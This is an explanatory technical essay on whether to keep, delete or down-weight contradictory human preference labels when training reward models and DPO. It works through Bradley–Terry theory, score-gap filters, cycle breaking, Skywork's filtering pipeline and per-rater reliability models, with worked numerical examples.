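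The calculation assumes that the filter can identify mistakes independently of which option won. Deleting every answer that contradicts the majority doesn't do this. When the answers for a pair split 7–3, it removes the three minority answers whether they are mistakes or accurate signs of a close call, and it keeps any mistakes among the seven.

### What a toy list can show

One small experiment trained a neural network to score the items on a list from comparisons between them, and tested the effect of contradictory comparisons. With consistent comparisons, the network reached a loss near zero after 20,000 training steps. It still recovered the correct order when 10% of the choices were random. When the choices contained a loop, it approximated the order reasonably well and gave the options in the loop similar scores.

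The test with random choices was mild because half of all random choices are right by luck. The error rate was therefore only about 5%, which raises the amount of data needed by a little under a quarter. The squeezing matches the arithmetic for the smallest cycle.

The experiment shows that fitting can still work when comparisons contradict each other. It cannot show that the closely spaced scores are correct, because indifference and a truly cyclic preference would both produce them. When the choices were consistent, the network also spaced the items about equally, and that spacing must have come from the training procedure rather than the comparisons. The toy list was also an easy case, because the errors were random by design and the network had many chances to learn about each of the few items.

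### How one deletion moves the other options

A fitted score depends on the whole network of comparisons, so one judgement might have perverse effects elsewhere. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested random-utility models against four conditions from economics and voting theory, and found that a large class of them, including Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry, satisfies two.

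Two properties support keeping every comparison. The first is Pareto efficiency, which means that if A beats B more often than it loses to B, and does better than B against every other option, then A's score is at least as high as B's. The second is monotonicity, which means that an extra judgement of "A over B" can only raise A and lower B relative to every other option. Raters can therefore be sure that choosing an option will not count against it.

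Monotonicity also means that deleting an "A over B" judgement can only lower A and raise B relative to the other options. Deleting the minority answers to a comparison therefore helps the majority's choice against options that were not in that comparison.

The models fail a third condition, that the scores should follow the majority whenever the majorities form a consistent order. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, with scores of 0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C, because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins. Noothigattu and colleagues also sampled three-option datasets with consistent majorities, and the Bradley–Terry order differed from the majority order in 16.6% of them.

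The model's scores depend on the size of each win, so deleting a single judgement can change which option comes first. If A still beats B and C by 3 to 2 each, but B beats C by 3 to 1, the scores are 0 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.74 for C. If a filter then deletes the one "C over B" judgement as an outlier but keeps the 3–2 splits as honest disagreements, B rises to 0.16 and overtakes A, although no judgement involving A has changed.

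The fourth condition, separability, requires that if a model ranks A above C when fitted to each of two datasets, it also does so when fitted to both together. Random-utility models fail this as well. In the example, raters prefer A to C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. One dataset also has C beating B by 100 to 1, and the other has B beating A by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either dataset ranks A above C, but a model fitted to both ranks C first and A last, because the lopsided wins for C over B and B over A outweigh the narrow preference for A over C. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible, but it means that a developer cannot predict the effect of keeping a batch of comparisons just by fitting that batch separately.

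### When the model's assumptions are wrong

Everything so far assumes that one set of scores generates the choices. Pukdee and colleagues ask what the usual training recovers when no such scores exist. They prove that, apart from a constant, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest possible match to people's choice rates, even if those rates are cyclic.

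This makes keeping all the data easier to defend, because the result has a clear meaning even when the model is wrong. But the result also depends on how often the developers asked about each pair. In the three-option example, suppose they had collected 100 A–C judgements instead of ten, with the same 60–40 split in favour of C. The preferences are the same, but the fitted order reverses to C, B, A, with gaps of about 0.13. Deleting the A–C judgements gives that pair no weight at all, while keeping everything retains whatever weights the data collection produced.

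The closest test of keeping contradictory judgements against removing them comes from ordinary classification, where several people label the same item. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compared training on every individual label with training on the majority label alone in *How many labelers do you have?*. Majority voting is a form of removal because it discards the minority answers and reduces the rest to one label.

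In one mathematical model with m labellers, the variance of the learned classifier falls roughly as 1/m when it is trained on every label, but only as 1/√m when it is trained on the majority vote, provided the formula linking scores to answers is correct. Training on the majority vote also makes the classifier overconfident. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of 25 raters will choose A about 85% of the time, so a model fitted to such votes would infer a gap of 1.7 between the scores of A and B instead of 0.41.

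If the formula is wrong, the majority vote can do better, because it keeps improving slowly as labellers are added, while the method that uses every label eventually stops improving. Cheng and colleagues conclude that cleaning can be worthwhile when nobody can model the labellers' uncertainty correctly. If a separate method can estimate how reliable each labeller is, they again find it better to use all the labels.

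They tested the predictions on 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, each with 39 labels from online workers. Using every label gave lower error and more accurate probabilities than using the majority vote. On a set of 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the two methods did about equally well, because the labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. When they kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, using every label again did better.

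These results support keeping contradictions where people really disagree, but they have limits. In the bird experiment, the researchers counted errors against the workers' own labels, not the true species, so a mistake shared by most workers would have counted as correct. The theory also assumes that all labellers use the same underlying criterion, which is doubtful for people choosing between chatbot replies. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar worry about pooled comparisons. The usual justification assumes one person with an imprecise view of the options and does not straightforwardly extend to a group whose members want different things.

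Cheng and colleagues also point out that later researchers can clean a dataset that includes the conflicting labels however they like, but can't restore labels that its creators threw away. The creators of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, no longer have the individual labels from which they built it. This is a good reason to store every comparison, but not necessarily to train every model on all of them.

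### When there is nothing to average

Random errors cancel out only if there are other judgements to cancel them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The fitted gap for the first pair is about right, but the fitted gap for the other pair is infinite whichever option wins. With a true gap of 1, the worse option wins a single comparison 27% of the time, even if no rater makes a mistake. When that happens, the model ranks the third option far above the best one, and a policy that maximises the score will choose it.

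Keeping every comparison does not help here, because the comparisons contain no contradiction. Deleting the stray answer would not help either. Nobody could tell that it was unusual, and removing it would leave the model with no information about the third option. The model needs more comparisons of that option with the other two.

Pukdee and colleagues measure how well comparisons overlap with a quantity called connectivity. It is low when two quite different sets of scores would give almost the same gaps on the pairs that raters judged. In simulations with 16 items and known scores, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Small gaps between options also made the order harder to learn, especially with little data. This is a further reason to be cautious about removing contradictory judgements. They are most common between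 similar options, so deleting every judgement of a disputed pair can cut the direct links between the options that are hardest to rank.

Keeping every comparison is harder to justify for language reward models. When each reply appears in only one comparison, other labels can correct a mistake only through features that the replies share. Suppose a rater clicks the wrong button and prefers a rude reply to a polite one. If the network scores politeness in general, thousands of other comparisons will outweigh that label. But a network large enough to recognise this particular pair can memorise the label and give the rude reply a high score, which no other comparison will correct. The averaging that justifies keeping random errors then doesn't happen.

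How much a network memorises depends partly on how long it is trained. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can start to rise after one pass through the data, and that developers therefore generally stop there. Stopping early limits how closely the network can fit any one label. But when each pair has only one label, the learned gap in utility between two options depends on the training schedule as well as on how often people disagree. The contradiction rate is therefore a less direct measure of how close the options are than it is with ten judgements of the same pair.

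## The case for removing unreliable comparisons

The strongest reason for removing wrong labels is that, when each pair has only one label, a reward model can memorise a mistake that no second rater will correct. Deleting a wrong label removes only one comparison out of perhaps a hundred thousand, and the model can still use what it learned from other comparisons of similar replies. So if developers can find most of the wrong labels, a smaller, cleaner dataset may produce a better reward model than the full one.

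### Why wrong labels stick

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, saw signs of this in HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot replies that Anthropic released in 2022. Accuracy on the tenth of the comparisons held back for testing peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell, while accuracy on the rest kept rising. One pass through the data takes about 5,000 steps, so the decline began roughly when training began to repeat the same labels. By 10,000 steps, most of the model's predictions were close to 0% or 100%, which is far too certain given that the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only 63% of the time.

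Developers who stop after one pass avoid much of this memorisation, but stopping early doesn't help where errors cluster. *CleanRM* (2026) includes a theorem about this for feedback in which raters mark single replies as good or bad. The expected loss for each reply is an average of the losses on the right and wrong labels, weighted by how likely each label is. When the chance of a wrong label is high, the loss on the wrong label dominates training.

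When raters judge the same near-tied pair many times, removing labels can help even if only about a third of the discarded labels are wrong. A filter needs to be more accurate when the reward model would memorise the labels it discards. Suppose a filter discards a label because a model trained on the other comparisons predicts the opposite preference. A reward model that memorises the label will be right about that pair whenever the rater was right, while one trained without it will still predict the opposite and be right whenever the rater was wrong. Removal therefore helps on these pairs only if more than half of the discarded labels are wrong.

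### The score gap

Wang and colleagues also developed a method for finding wrong labels that several later filters have adopted. Their method uses each comparison's score gap, which is the reward model's score for the reply the rater chose minus its score for the reply the rater rejected. A negative gap means that the model scored the rejected reply higher. Because the gap depends partly on the order of the training data, the researchers trained ten models on the same comparisons in different random orders and averaged the ten gaps.

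The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such comparison, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86, which corresponds to a 0.3% chance of that choice. The gap was 0.0027 for two nearly identical clarifying questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for a refusal to reveal a singer's home address compared with a reply that gave an address.

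To check whether low gaps meant wrong labels, the researchers had GPT-4 judge the held-back comparisons, grouped by gap into sets of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 95.6% of the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of a group near zero and only 16.4% of the group with the lowest gaps. If GPT-4 is right, about five in six labels in the lowest group are wrong, well above the half needed to justify removal, and the break-even point is close to a gap of zero. GPT-4 is a reasonable stand-in for a person here, since human judges comparing the finished chatbots agreed with it 91% of the time and with each other 93%.

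Next, they divided the training comparisons into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the held-back comparisons, the next two were right about half the time, and the other six were all useful. The model trained on the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell very quickly, apparently because it was learning superficial patterns.

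However, the researchers preferred flipping or softening doubtful labels to deleting them, because models trained on the two lowest tenths did much better when the labels were reversed. In the conference version of the study, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots trained with the resulting reward models. On 100 harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the replies of the chatbot trained with flipped labels 66 times and those of the ordinary chatbot 10 times. On 100 ordinary requests, each won 20 times and the rest were ties.

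Later filters often delete the labels instead. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, define a filter that averages each comparison's gap across eight models and removes the 10% to 40% of comparisons with the lowest averages. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which concerns reward models for images and text, flips the half of the negative-gap labels with the lowest gaps, then removes the comparisons that do not agree with its own trained reward model.

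### Proxies, clear winners and committees

*Preference Consistency Matters* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method called self-curation, which trains proxy models on the dataset itself and uses them to select the consistent labels. The largest improvement it reports on instruction-following tasks, across several learning algorithms and proxies of varying ability, is 33%. The method needs no outside judge, but it shares a weakness with the score gap. A proxy that trains for too long will memorise the wrong labels too, so it flags nothing for removal.

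Some selection rules also favour comparisons with a clear winner. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the Bradley–Terry model and calculate how much the loss on a finite sample differs from the expected loss. They find that the mean squared error is lower for comparisons with large, consistent preference differences. In their experiments with three open-source models, filtering by preference difference gave more accurate reward models and better-aligned language models. This could work partly because labels on clear cases are rarely wrong.

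The Bradley–Terry model also gives an argument against this rule. The information that one label carries about the utility gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of preferring the better option. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so one label on an even pair carries more information than five labels on a lopsided one. A dataset limited to clear winners has few errors but provides little information about close calls.

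All of these methods can rely on models trained on the suspect labels. A committee of outside reward models avoids this. Yeh and colleagues, who had three people re-judge 160 of Anthropic's pairs, proposed such a committee. Yeh and Li build theirs from six high-scoring public models. Each model scores both replies, and votes against the label if it scores the rejected reply higher. The developer can discard a comparison when more than half of the models vote against its label, or only when all six do.

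Suppose each of the six models votes against a quarter of the sound labels. If the models make their mistakes independently, at least four of them will vote against only 3.8% of the sound labels. If they all make the same mistakes, the committee will discard 25% of the sound labels, even if it requires a unanimous vote.

### Breaking cycles

A computer can find contradictions without a reward model by looking for cycles in the comparisons. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the computer can quickly find every option that lies on a cycle, but choosing which arrows to delete is much harder.

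The usual aim is to remove every loop by deleting as few comparisons as possible, which mathematicians call the minimum feedback arc set problem. Reversing the comparisons in a smallest such set also removes every loop, so the same set solves the problem of finding the fewest reversals. Both problems are equivalent to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and C to D, but also prefers D to A. These six comparisons contain three loops, and only "D over A" belongs to all three, so it is the only comparison whose deletion leaves a consistent ranking (A, B, C, D). The other comparisons therefore give a reason to suspect this one, which they would not do in a simple loop of three options.

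Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings to check, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Smarter searches can skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every large case quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses exhaustive search for up to ten options and suggests an established approximation for larger sets.

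In their work, a language model acts as a judge during reinforcement learning and compares every pair among several replies to the same request. The method then deletes the fewest comparisons needed to remove the conflicts and scores each reply by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In the example above, the deletion changes the scores from +1, +1, −1 and −1 to +2, +1, −1 and −2, which breaks both ties.

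On test questions with four candidate answers each, the judges produced cycles on an average of 4.9% of questions, and the worst judge on 6.7%. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles on 62.5%, so these judges were quite consistent. The researchers trained a language model on the judge's feedback and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. The model scored 51.2 without any deletions, 52.7 after deleting the fewest comparisons needed to break the cycles, 51.6 after breaking the cycles at random, and 51.0 after reversing comparisons. Each figure is the best score from any point in two training runs, so the 1.5-point gain could easily be luck.

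Surprisingly, across four wordings of the judge's instructions, higher accuracy was closely correlated with more cycles. The wording with the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, produced cycles on 2.3% of the questions, and the wording with the highest, 85.7%, produced them on 6.7%. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that always chose the longer reply would never produce a cycle, but it could still choose the wrong reply.

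Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, found much the same when they used cycles to clean training data for AI judges. They had a large model compare 14 systems' answers to the same questions, in both orders, and treated a changed verdict as a tie. Within each group of answers connected by cycles, they ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped every judgement that contradicted the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data. Judges trained on the rest left 50.5% of answers in cycles, compared with 64.3% for judges trained on everything. Agreement with people was only 0.6% higher for the judges trained on the cleaned data.

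*BlitzRank* (2026) gets a consistent order without deleting comparisons by treating all the options in a loop as tied and ranking the resulting tiers. That suits a loop of three near-equal options, but in the four-option example it would tie all four because of a single suspicious comparison.

None of this helps much with typical human data, because loops can appear only when raters compare the same replies with several others.

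### Filtering 40 million comparisons

Developers of a filter can also ask people to check some of the labels, then use those checks to judge the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this on a very large scale. The Skywork AI team gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They put all the human labels into the first of two stages, so the second stage filters labels that no person gave.

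The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. Language models described each comparison, including the type of task and how objective and controversial the choice was. Human annotators then gave some of the comparisons "gold" labels, following detailed guidelines and using search engines and AI tools to check facts and code. The team tested a reward model against the gold labels and, for each mistake, found up to eight similar unverified comparisons. Several language models labelled these comparisons, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide, and the team trained the next reward model on the results.

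In the second stage, the team trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified labels alone. They kept an existing label if it agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. As an experiment, they flipped labels from the discarded pool and added them back.

Liu and colleagues expect cycles to cluster in subjective and controversial comparisons, which make up about a quarter of the data. They asked annotators to start with the objective comparisons and to discard any pair they couldn't decide, such as two replies that ask the same clarifying question in different words. The second stage of the filter removes cycles without searching for them, because labels that all agree with the gold model's scores cannot form a cycle. The filter thus makes the data consistent without solving the minimum-reversal problem, but it settles each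 conflict in favour of the gold model, even if most of the original labels disagree with it.

The team tested the second stage by having people judge random samples of the kept and flipped comparisons. It repeated the test with two of its older reward models in place of the new ones.

| Models used as the filter | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B model | 69% | 57% |
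| Older 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

The last row is impressive, although people still disagreed with about one kept label in seven. In another test, the team had language models and people relabel the gold comparisons. Language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The gold labels came from annotators who had such tools and followed the team's guidelines, so these results do not show that unaided people are worse judges of what users want.

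The resulting reward models support the claim that a small clean dataset can beat a large noisy one. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons brought almost no improvement, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also noticed that mixing comparisons with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. If this is right, contradictory labels do more harm than they would by just cancelling out, but they describe the observation as under-studied.

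Most of the improvement seems to have come from the human checks. After eight rounds, the average benchmark score was 72.2 with the original data, 74.2 with automatic filtering alone, and 79.0 with human-guided filtering. Adding the flipped labels raised it to 83.0. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure improved it by 3.2.

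Those scores are also biased towards removal. Liu and colleagues note that the comparisons in several benchmarks have one strongly preferred reply. Discarding disputed comparisons makes the training data more like these benchmarks, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has become better at close calls.

### Surprising labels that are right

The main objection to these filters is that a model trained on the data can show only whether a label is unexpected, not whether it is wrong. Suppose raters usually prefer detailed recipes, but a few comparisons involve a user with a nut allergy, and the rater rightly chooses a short recipe without nuts over a detailed one with them. If there are too few of these cases for the model to learn the exception, their gaps will be negative, just like the gaps of careless clicks. The filter will then delete them, and no later model trained on the cleaned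 data can learn the exception either.

A simple example reproduces three of Wang and colleagues' main findings about HH-RLHF without any wrong labels. Suppose raters choose the longer reply 75% of the time and always have good reasons, but length is the only pattern that the models can learn. All ten models will learn to prefer the longer reply, and 25% of the gaps will be negative. A model trained only on the comparisons with negative gaps will learn to prefer the shorter reply and will match just 25% of new labels. A model trained on the same comparisons with their labels flipped will match 75%.

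Repeated filtering makes the problem worse. After one round, every remaining label in this example favours the longer reply, so the next models will have no evidence against the rule and will be even more confident in it. This is a risk for *DT2IT-MRM*, which alternates between filtering the data and retraining the model. The amount of error is also hard to estimate. *CleanRM* notes that feedback with errors does not generally reveal how often each kind of reply is mislabelled, and assumes a small set of clean feedback for calibration.

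The example cannot explain why GPT-4 rejected so many of the lowest labels, unless GPT-4 also tends to choose longer responses. Choices like "That's a tough one" are surely mistakes, and a filter that removes only the most negative gaps will mostly catch such mistakes. Removing every label with a negative gap is harder to defend, because even a model with the true scores would give a negative gap to 27% of the labels on pairs one point apart. Raters sometimes choose the worse of two close options.

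The conference version of Wang and colleagues' study gives another reason for caution. At its best, the reward model trained on the original labels matched the held-back human labels more often than the models trained on corrected ones. The researchers concluded that the model was fitting noise, because its advantage disappeared when GPT-4 supplied the test labels. But no model can predict random errors in labels it has never seen. Unless the advantage was a fluke, the original model had learned a pattern in how Anthropic's raters choose, and correcting the labels had weakened that pattern. The pattern may have been a bias or a real preference that GPT-4 does not share.

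An outside judge solves part of the problem because it did not learn from the suspect labels. It can recognise that nuts are dangerous to someone with an allergy even if the dataset contains only one such case. It can also spot a mistake that most of the raters made, which measuring agreement within the dataset would not reveal.

But outside judges also make mistakes, as the Skywork test shows. When the older reward models would have flipped a label, people agreed with the change only 57% to 61% of the time, barely above the break-even rate of 50%. Using both older models did not help, probably because they had similar faults. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their committee from that leaderboard, so its six votes may be equivalent to considerably fewer than six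 independent ones.

Using a language model as the judge may reduce dependence on other reward models, but it also changes what the labels measure. If GPT-4 decides which human judgements to keep, the reward model learns the preferences that people and GPT-4 share. This does little harm when the question is whether a program runs, but it matters more for subjective questions, where Skywork's language models agreed with people least often.

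Human checkers are the best judges in these studies, but also the most expensive. Liu and colleagues put the cost at 10 to 70 cents per comparison, and their annotators worked for about nine months. The objection also partly applies to human checkers. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators followed instructions about what a good reply should contain, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. The people who checked the filter may have applied the same standard, which would help explain why they agreed with 92% of its flips.

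## The case for keeping doubtful comparisons at reduced weight

A filter either keeps a comparison or deletes it, even when the evidence against the label is weak. Giving doubtful labels less weight avoids that choice. If a label has a chance e of being wrong and the two options are nearly tied, its ideal weight is proportional to 1 − 2e. A label that is certainly right therefore gets full weight, and the weight falls to zero as the chance of error rises to 50%.

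Suppose that 50 labels each have a 10% chance of being wrong and another 50 each have a 40% chance. With ideal weights, the 100 labels carry as much information as 34 error-free ones. Deleting the less reliable half leaves the equivalent of 32, and weighting all the labels equally gives 25. If the chances are instead 20% and 30%, ideal weights give 26, deletion gives 18 and equal weights give 25. Ideal weights do best in both cases, but they are only slightly better than deletion in the first and equal weights in the second. Poorly estimated weights could easily do worse than either alternative, so the benefit of weighting depends heavily on how the error rates are obtained.

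### One error rate for every answer

The simplest approach is to assume a single rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which amounts to a 5% chance of a wrong answer. The prediction becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 σ(s(A) − s(B)) + 0.05

The change allows for people sometimes pressing the wrong button, even when the choice is clear. The plain Bradley–Terry formula puts the chance of choosing the worse option at 0.7% for a gap of 5, and lower for larger gaps. The new formula keeps that chance at 5% or more, however large the gap.

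A label that contradicts a gap of 5 therefore adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, and no label can add more than 3.0. Its gradient on the scores shrinks even more, from 0.99 to 0.11, while a label that contradicts a gap of 1 keeps most of its gradient (0.61 instead of 0.73). So the formula mainly weakens the labels to which the model assigns very low probability, which are also the first ones a filter would delete. It shares a filter's weakness, because a correct label that the model has not yet learned to predict also loses most of its influence.

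With a higher assumed error rate, the formula can turn a cycle into a ranking. For one judgement each of A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit at an error rate of 5% is still three equal scores, with a loss of 2.08. At 20%, scores that follow two of the labels and treat the third as an error bring the loss down towards 2.06 as the gaps between scores grow. Any of the three labels could be treated as the error, and the starting point of training determines which one is. This choice is as arbitrary as deleting one label at random.

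Two other methods with a single rate are common in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Instead, a reply's score is

s(reply) = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

and training minimises the usual loss on the differences between these scores. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, replaces the loss for each comparison with

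(1 − e) × loss of the recorded answer + e × loss of the opposite answer

The corrected loss of robust DPO, by Chowdhury and colleagues, replaces the plus sign with a minus and divides the result by 1 − 2e. The two formulas look alike but have opposite effects. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods by how strongly each label pushes the model. Its formulas give the following values for an error rate of 5%.

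| Method | Label contradicts a gap of 5 | Label contradicts a gap of 1 | Label agrees with a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Allowance for random answers | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.94 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Robust DPO | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

Only the allowance for random answers gives a very surprising label much less weight. Label smoothing subtracts 0.05 from every push, which hardly weakens the effect of a wrong label. It helps later in training, once the model gives the recorded answer a probability above 95%. The push then turns negative and moves the two scores back together, so the model cannot become extremely confident in a label it has memorised.

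But label smoothing further shrinks utility gaps that wrong answers have already shrunk. If everyone prefers A but a fifth of the answers are wrong, the recorded split is 80–20 and the plain loss gives a gap of only 1.39. Label smoothing with e = 0.2 changes the target split to 68–32, which reduces the gap to 0.75.

Robust DPO widens the gaps instead, by adding e / (1 − 2e) to every label's push on the model, whether the label is right or wrong. Here e is the assumed error rate. In the 80–20 example, with e = 0.2, the 80 labels for A and the 20 for B balance only when the model gives A a probability of 100%, which is correct. The corrected loss is unbiased in this sense only if e equals the true error rate.

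When each pair has only one label, labelling errors can't be averaged out. The gradient never falls to zero, even when the model already agrees with the label, so a network that can memorise individual pairs will keep driving their scores apart, including those of mislabelled pairs, unless something else stops it, such as a short training run. Even so, robust DPO did better than ordinary DPO and other common remedies in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests on film reviews and Anthropic's comparisons.

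All three methods assume that a wrong answer is equally likely on every pair and from every rater, which the studies of repeated judgements contradict. They also need a value for the error rate. If the assumed rate is 5% but raters split 97–3 on some pair, the formula with the random-answer allowance can't reach 97% at any gap, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

### A rate for each rater

Crowdsourcing researchers have long estimated a separate error rate for each worker. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe several such models. In Crowd-BT, from 2013, the chance that a given rater prefers A to B is

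k σ(d) + (1 − k) σ(−d)

where d is A's score minus B's, and k is the rater's reliability. A rater with k = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with k = ½ tosses a coin, and one with k = 0 reports the opposite of what the model predicts. Shejole and colleagues use a different formula for their own method, which an earlier model called HBTL shares:

σ(b d), with b between −1 and 1

The two formulas describe different kinds of error. Crowd-BT suits a rater who sometimes clicks without looking. With k = 0.8, the rater picks the better option 64% of the time at a utility gap of 1 and only 80% of the time at a gap of 5. The formula with b suits a rater who looks every time but can't see small differences. With b = 0.5, the rater picks the better option 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 92% at a gap of 5.

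Neither the scores nor the reliabilities are known at the start, so the program estimates them in turn. It begins with provisional scores, estimates each rater's reliability, b, from how closely that rater's answers follow the scores, and then refits the scores using those reliabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the values settle. Answers from a rater with b near zero end up with almost no influence, and answers from a rater with negative b count in reverse.

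This works only if the raters overlap. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that raters make independent mistakes. If one rater is right with probability a₁ and another with probability a₂, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The rate at which two raters agree gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies, so it can't show which rater is careless. A third rater adds one unknown and two equations. If the first two raters agree with each other on 82% of the pairs and each agrees with the third on 58%, one solution is that the first two are right 90% of the time and the third 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% fit equally well, so choosing between the solutions requires assuming that most raters are usually right. Raters who judge entirely separate options provide no such equations.

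But the same agreement rates can have another cause. Suppose the third rater never makes a mistake, but wants the opposite of what the others want on 40% of the pairs. They then agree with each of the other two at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, which is again 58%. The program would estimate that this rater is wrong 40% of the time and reduce the weight of all their answers. It can't distinguish a minority with different values from a group of careless raters, even with more data of the same kind.

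The formula with b also leaves the scale of the scores undetermined, because doubling every score and halving every b changes none of the predictions. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the spread of the scores by convention. This convention doesn't affect the order of the options, but it partly determines the size of the gaps between their scores, which reinforcement learning also uses.

On real data, the gains are small. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 comparisons from 4,091 workers, who judged which of two people in photographs was older. Plain Bradley–Terry scores put 79.01% of pairs in the right order by true age, and their method put 79.21%. The creators of that dataset had already removed workers who failed questions with very large age differences, which probably left little to gain. On 11,763 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read, their method raised accuracy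 from 68.04% to 69.59%, but the older Crowd-BT reached 70.02%.

Estimating workers' reliability brought large gains when the researchers added artificial spammers to the photograph data. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen and some gave reversed answers. As their share rose to 44% of all workers, the plain model's ranking got much worse, while the rankings from methods that estimate reliability worsened far less. These methods also needed enough answers from each worker to have an advantage. In simulations without reversed answers, they did slightly worse than the simple methods when data were scarce, because they had more quantities to estimate.

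Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, bring this approach to language models. They first record every judgement as a preference for the first reply, a preference for the second, or a tie. They then estimate a table for each rater that gives the probability of each answer for each possible truth. The table can show habits, such as calling too many pairs ties, as well as overall accuracy. The rater's reliability is the average probability of a right answer across the three possible truths.

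These estimates affect training in two ways. The program picks the most probable true answer for each pair, and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. It then weights the remaining pairs by how far the reliable raters agree:

weight = ½ (tanh(agreement / λ) + 1)

Here the agreement measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice, and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair that equally reliable raters split 3–2 gets 0.51, so even a badly divided pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

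Huang and colleagues used the disagreements already present in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and added no artificial errors, so their test is more realistic than most. They trained two small language models with DPO and two related methods, and compared the results with those from training on majority labels. Of the 36 benchmark scores, 32 were higher than with majority labels and four were lower, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. With ordinary DPO on MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The biggest gains came where training on majority labels had given very poor results. With one method on HelpSteer2, Llama's raw win rate on another benchmark rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the model had scored 31.6% before any of this training.

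The weights seem to have contributed little. Using them without the reliability estimates lowered the Arena-Hard score to 42.5%, below ordinary DPO, while using the estimated labels without the weights gave 45.4%. The estimates also raised the share of pairs counted as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, and the program deleted all of those pairs. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from removing doubtful comparisons, although it is designed to reduce their weight.

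Some of the reliability estimates are also weakly supported. Most of MultiPref's 227 raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but most of those with very low scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as one person. They assume a single true preference for each pair, though they describe it as a statistical summary of the raters' answers, not an objectively correct choice.

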